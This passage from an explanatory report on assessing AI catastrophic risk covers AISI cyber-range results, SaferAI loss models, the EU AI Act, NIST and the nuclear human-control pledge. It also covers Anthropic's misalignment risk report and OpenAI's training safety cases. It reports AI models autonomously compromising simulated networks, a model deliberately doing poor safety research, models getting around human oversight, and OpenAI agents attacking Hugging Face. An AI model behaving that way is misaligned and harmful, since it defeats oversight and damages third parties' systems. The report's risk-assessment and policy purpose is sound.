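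The trial also gives a reason not to multiply uplift as if tasks were independent. Multiplying an uplift of 1.42 across three tasks would imply that the whole sequence is about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. That is more than twice the uplift of 1.32 that the researchers estimated for the core sequence with their own model. The comparison is rough because 1.42 is a prediction for a typical task, not a measurement of these three.

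A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They also let participants attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the tasks depended on one another by design.

The participants, however, were beginners, and the models dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is very weak evidence about what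 a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### A network attack from start to finish

Researchers can test a whole cyberattack much more safely, because a simulated network has no real victims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise called The Last Ones, in which an AI model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators can group the steps into nine milestones to give partial credit.

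AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of an exercise called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also finished a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

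These results don't fit the simple formula very well. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would mean about a 95 percent chance of success at each step. About one attempt in five would then reach the end, but none of Opus 4.6's ten attempts did. That could be bad luck, since all ten would fall short about one time in eleven. It could also be that a few steps are much harder than the rest.

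AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar case. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters to an assessor because a model that lacks one skill could get much further with a small improvement or a hint from a person, while poor planning would probably hold it back in many other attacks too.

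The chance of success also depends on how long the model can keep trying. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit. A success rate for a step therefore means little unless the assessor also states the token limit.

The Last Ones was easier than attacking a real company with good security, because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI responded by building a harder exercise called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, building it took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

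In December 2026, AISI announced that two AI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168.

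Zero Energy also has no fixed list of steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI deliberately planted no route into the network, so the models had to find their own. The problem of detours is most serious here, because an assessor who listed the steps of an attack beforehand and rated AI's help with each might have rated steps that the models never used.

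The result is still far from proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. AISI turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people watching it, and some of its security features were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a minimum, because the models showed research abilities that AISI had not seen before.

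A model can still look more capable on separate challenges than on longer scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, but averaged 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably.

### Turning test scores into expected losses

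The French non-profit SaferAI has tried to estimate how much damage attackers would do with models that reach a given test score. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimate the expected damage per year:

$$\text{Annual damage} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

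Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage if it does.

In a hypothetical example, ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to about $51 million. Someone who looked only at the success rate would see an increase from 5 to 7.5 percent and miss most of the change.

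To estimate $P$, Murray and colleagues divide each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that groups what attackers do into 14 "tactics". They don't assume that the steps are independent. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one and a certain level of AI ability:

$$P=\prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the AI's score on a benchmark. Including $B$ accounts for some of the link between steps, because a better model is likely to help with many of them.

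The scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in each by difficulty and ask what an attacker could do with an AI that can solve everything up to a certain task. They start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimate each number again for AI as good as the best of October 2025, when the top scores were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. They also make estimates for an AI that can solve all the tasks. They then draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

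AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The expected damage fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think a flaw in how the estimators handled uncertainty also contributed. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the models.

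Most of these numbers came from a language model simulating five experts. Nine human experts worked on only one model, of a ransomware attack, because it alone required 50 estimates from each of them. The language model supplied the estimates for the other eight. It also estimated the ransomware model, where its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences grow because the formula multiplies its factors, and in some comparisons the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was more than ten times as large as the language model's.

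Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions make the risk look larger. But the figures may be too low because the estimates predate the AI models that solved AISI's exercises. The comparisons between scenarios are probably more useful than the totals.

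The method also works best for attacks that already happen often. Police reports and company records give some idea of how many ransomware groups there are, but there are no comparable yearly counts for engineered pandemics. If the baseline is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the assessor has to guess the new risk directly. Even in the cyber models, experts find it hard to include rare, enormous losses when they estimate an average.

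### Does multiplying make the danger look too small?

A dispute over a much shorter chain shows how the choice of stages can affect the result. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

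| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and is highly capable | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
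| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the danger far greater, objected to this method. His objection draws on what Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who break an event into many stages tend to avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, and they don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They also forget that the event could happen in other ways. Each mistake lowers the final estimate, and adding more stages lowers it further.

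Carlsmith's defence is that each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the method does not treat the premises as independent. He presented the figures as rough judgements and encouraged readers to substitute their own. Someone who gave each premise 95 percent would get a total of 74 percent, so a six-premise argument doesn't have to produce a low answer. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

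His reply answers the objection that multiplication is invalid, but not the worry about how people choose the numbers. Someone can label a probability "conditional" without having fully imagined the condition. The worry is also greater for an attack with 32 steps than for an argument with six premises. An assessor who never went above 90 percent for any step could not put the chance of success above about 3 percent, however capable the AI was.

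Not multiplying the probabilities would lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who hears that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of success at each step may well conclude that the attack will probably work, but if the steps are independent and the attacker can't retry, the chance is 19 percent.

For cyberattacks, an assessor can check the product against an end-to-end test of the whole project. If she estimates 19 percent and the model finishes six attempts out of ten, something is wrong with her steps or her numbers. Nobody can responsibly run such a test for a biological weapon, but she could at least repeat the calculation under different assumptions about who the attackers are. For the mixed group of experts and beginners, she would report both 3 percent and 36 percent and explain that the difference comes entirely from whether the same people tend to succeed at every step.

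## Laws and company policies that judge AI by its use

Governments have to make rules about AI before they have reliable estimates of every step in an attack. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), mostly avoids the need for such estimates by sorting AI systems according to what they are for.

### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

A system's classification under the Act depends mainly on its "intended purpose". The European Commission explains this as the use that the provider (usually the company that develops the system) has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's documents. A regulator therefore starts with those documents and may never need to test what the model can do.

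The Act's original list of banned practices had eight entries, including social scoring and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. These bans protect individual rights and have little to do with catastrophes. AI systems used for tasks on a power grid or in a hospital are more likely to fall into the next category, high-risk systems. Companies may sell these if they manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

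A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies to products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The second applies to eight areas of use listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

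European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also added two bans.

| Rule | Main legal test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | The practice is on the list | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities | 2 August 2025 |
| Two new bans | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
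| High-risk uses in Annex III | Purpose falls within a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Product or safety component that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The grid's maintenance agent is hard to classify. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the 2026 amendments, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The agent's supplier could call it an efficiency tool and point out that an engineer enters every date. That argument becomes much weaker once the agent can write to the schedule directly.

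Some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are also exempt, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider, which has the most to gain from a lenient decision, makes the initial decision on whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

The transitional rules leave another gap. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose the electricity operator buys the agent in 2026 and grants it write permission in 2028. The blackout risk rises fiftyfold, but the supplier has not changed the software, so lawyers could argue that the design is the same. The operator might still take on the provider's duties under another rule, which applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose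 so that it becomes high-risk.

The two new bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A test based only on purpose would be too easy to evade, because few companies would admit to selling an image generator for either use. Legislators therefore wrote the bans so that a provider also breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and the system's design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A person who uses the system breaks the law only if their purpose is to produce such material.

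This division of responsibility is sensible because a developer can find out what its system does, and users know what they want from it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, rather than its list of bans, address the danger that a system will help people make biological weapons.

### Why the EU added rules for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the later addition of these rules to the rapid spread of generative AI. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose for a regulator to classify. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on one can test how the tool treats job applicants, but it can't inspect the model's training or fix a flaw in its parameters.

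The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most capable general models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The effect on the market could come from the model's reach or from its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

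The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Engineers often estimate this number as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about $9\times10^{24}$, just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it comes to $1.2\times10^{25}$ and crosses it. The formula includes nothing about what anyone will do with the model.

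Developers of these models must test them (including adversarially), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind in November 2023, during the final negotiations. They argued that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that safety is not a property of models. Judging AI by its use works well for the recruitment tool, where a provider declares a purpose and a regulator can inspect the result, but badly for a customer who secretly wants to attack a water company, since no provider will declare that purpose.

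Compute is also a crude measure of danger. A small model trained only on biological data might fall below the threshold and still help design a pathogen, while a large one might be fairly harmless. The threshold also ignores computation after training, although AISI found that models could get further in a simulated attack when they had more tokens. The law doesn't depend on compute alone, however, because the Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models, and it may take the number of users into account.

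Another objection is cost. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros at the time, and only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. The burden therefore fell on firms that could probably afford it. But more firms will cross a fixed threshold as training becomes cheaper.

The best argument for the second track is that only the developer can fix a flaw that every product built on its model inherits. But whether this track applies still depends partly on what the developer does with the model. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research could therefore escape many of this track's duties,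 though the model might be more dangerous inside the company than in a customer's hands.

### What the NIST framework has an organisation record

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "map" function is the closest to an assessment by task. An organisation writes down what a system is for and where it will work before deciding how to measure the risks. The maintenance agent's record might include these entries:

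| What to record | Example for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, setting and users | Plans repairs at least seven days ahead, for the operator's own planners |
| Specific task and method | A language model proposes dates for taking lines out of service |
| Limits of the system's knowledge | Unreliable in storms |
| How people use and oversee its output | An engineer checks and enters every date |
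| Risks from other companies' components | Faulty model updates or demand forecasts |
| Likelihood and size of each impact | A blackout about once in 5,000 years, with 20 deaths |

*The entries are illustrative.*

The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. The record also covers positive effects, so a grid operator can compare the agent with the human planners it would replace.

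This record would capture the new write permission better than the EU's categories do, because its entry on human oversight would no longer be true, though somebody would have to update the entry. The framework also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation decides how much it will tolerate, so two operators could fill in identical records and reach opposite decisions.

NIST also found that recording particular uses was not enough. In its July 2024 companion document on generative AI, it recognised that risks can arise in a model, in a particular application or across a whole ecosystem. The document lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that sells a general chatbot has to consider that risk even if the chatbot's stated purpose is to answer homework questions.

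### A ban on one task

For a few tasks, a government may decide that no record or safeguard is good enough. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues would likewise keep AI from controlling these weapons directly.

The commitment is a political statement without definitions or inspections. Read literally, it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still analyse satellite images, warn of incoming missiles, select targets and recommend a response. American policy is broader. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" should cover the most important warnings.

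In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A rule that required human control of only the final launch decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace Petrov with software that passed every alarm to its leaders. The leaders would still have controlled the decision, but they would have had only a few minutes to decide, using a false report.

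Checking compliance would be very hard. The two countries could describe their chains of command to each other, or demonstrate in an exercise that nobody can send a launch order without a physical action by two people. A mechanical lock with no connection to a computer would be easier to verify than software, which the host could change after the inspectors left. But inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret equipment, and they couldn't tell whether a leader would question an AI system's advice in a crisis.

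Unlike most rules about AI, a ban of this kind doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so nobody has to revise it when a better one comes out. It may also hold without inspections, since leaders have their own reasons to keep this decision for themselves. A government would be most tempted to break the ban if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, because automatic retaliation might then look like a safety measure.

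### From capability thresholds to risk reports

AI companies first based their safety policies on the model itself. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits in advance to keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. Many of these policies came to include capability thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, which apply regardless of how customers use the model.

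Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't show which use would cause harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect in February, therefore requires Risk Reports that also consider the safeguards in place. Anthropic had tried the idea the year before in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which concentrated on the use of its models within Anthropic and major governments, where the company expected them to have the most power. For each pathway to a catastrophe, the report assessed how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to trouble, and anything specific to that pathway. The evidence on capabilities was strong against plans that required many reliable, hidden actions, but weaker against a single harmful act.

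Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. It has 186 pages and covers four threat models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. The report also revises the capability thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the newer method hasn't replaced them.

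The section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It has eight pathways. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that the seventh concerns other AI organisations and the eighth major governments. The rest concern Anthropic itself, where a model might, for instance, deliberately do poor work on safety research. In simplified form, the section's argument adds up the expected harm as follows:

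$$H=\sum_k h_k(1-m_k)+h_{\text{other}}+h_{\text{eng}}$$

Here $k$ is one of three kinds of misalignment: known; unknown and pervasive (present in every use); or unknown and limited to certain contexts. The term $h_k$ is the harm it would cause without safeguards, and $m_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. The last two terms cover pathways missing from the list and misalignment that someone creates on purpose.

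In an invented example, misalignment limited to certain contexts has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and safeguards stop it 99 percent of the time, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance. Pervasive misalignment has only a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, but safeguards stop it only 60 percent of the time because AI systems that help run them share the flaw. That leaves a 0.4 percent chance, four times the remaining risk from the limited kind.

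Anthropic has to base its argument that pervasive misalignment is rare on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests of the new ones, because no list of uses can show this. It considers such misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. Half of the section's eight main claims are about what the models can do or how they tend to behave, although the pathways are organised around places and kinds of work.

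The report's other revised rating, for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, changed because of one overlooked use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes exchanges with contractors that went unfiltered over eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed this when it rated the risk in February, and it has since revised the rating for the worse. The risk may still be low, but the earlier rating relied on a safeguard that was missing from one large category of use.

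Outsiders could check only part of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. That agreement is useful, but the reviewers couldn't independently confirm the evidence behind it. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which is little help against a flaw that Claude might share or hide.

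### Safety cases for training

A developer can also use a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Clymer and colleagues applied to a whole deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety cases to deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) allows them to cover development too, including training and fine-tuning.

OpenAI had particular reason to consider the risks of training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU and California rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around human oversight. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening network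 access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September.

A safety case for training is difficult to make because the model changes during the run, whereas in the maintenance agent's case the model stayed the same and a new permission raised the risk. Suppose a developer shows that its barriers can contain any model as good at hacking as its last one. If the new model is better than that three weeks into the run, the argument no longer applies, even though the exercises, tools and permissions are the same. The developer would therefore have to state in advance the level of ability at which it would stop the run, which amounts to a capability threshold.

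Classifying AI by its use is most promising where an organisation can state a purpose and a regulator can hold it to that purpose, as with a recruitment tool or an agent on the power grid. Even in these cases the evidence is thin, because the EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. Legislators went back to regulating the model itself when providers had no single purpose to declare or had good reason to hide their purpose. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Such rules could apply before anyone has a product to classify, but a regulator would still need to know what tools and connections the model has during training.
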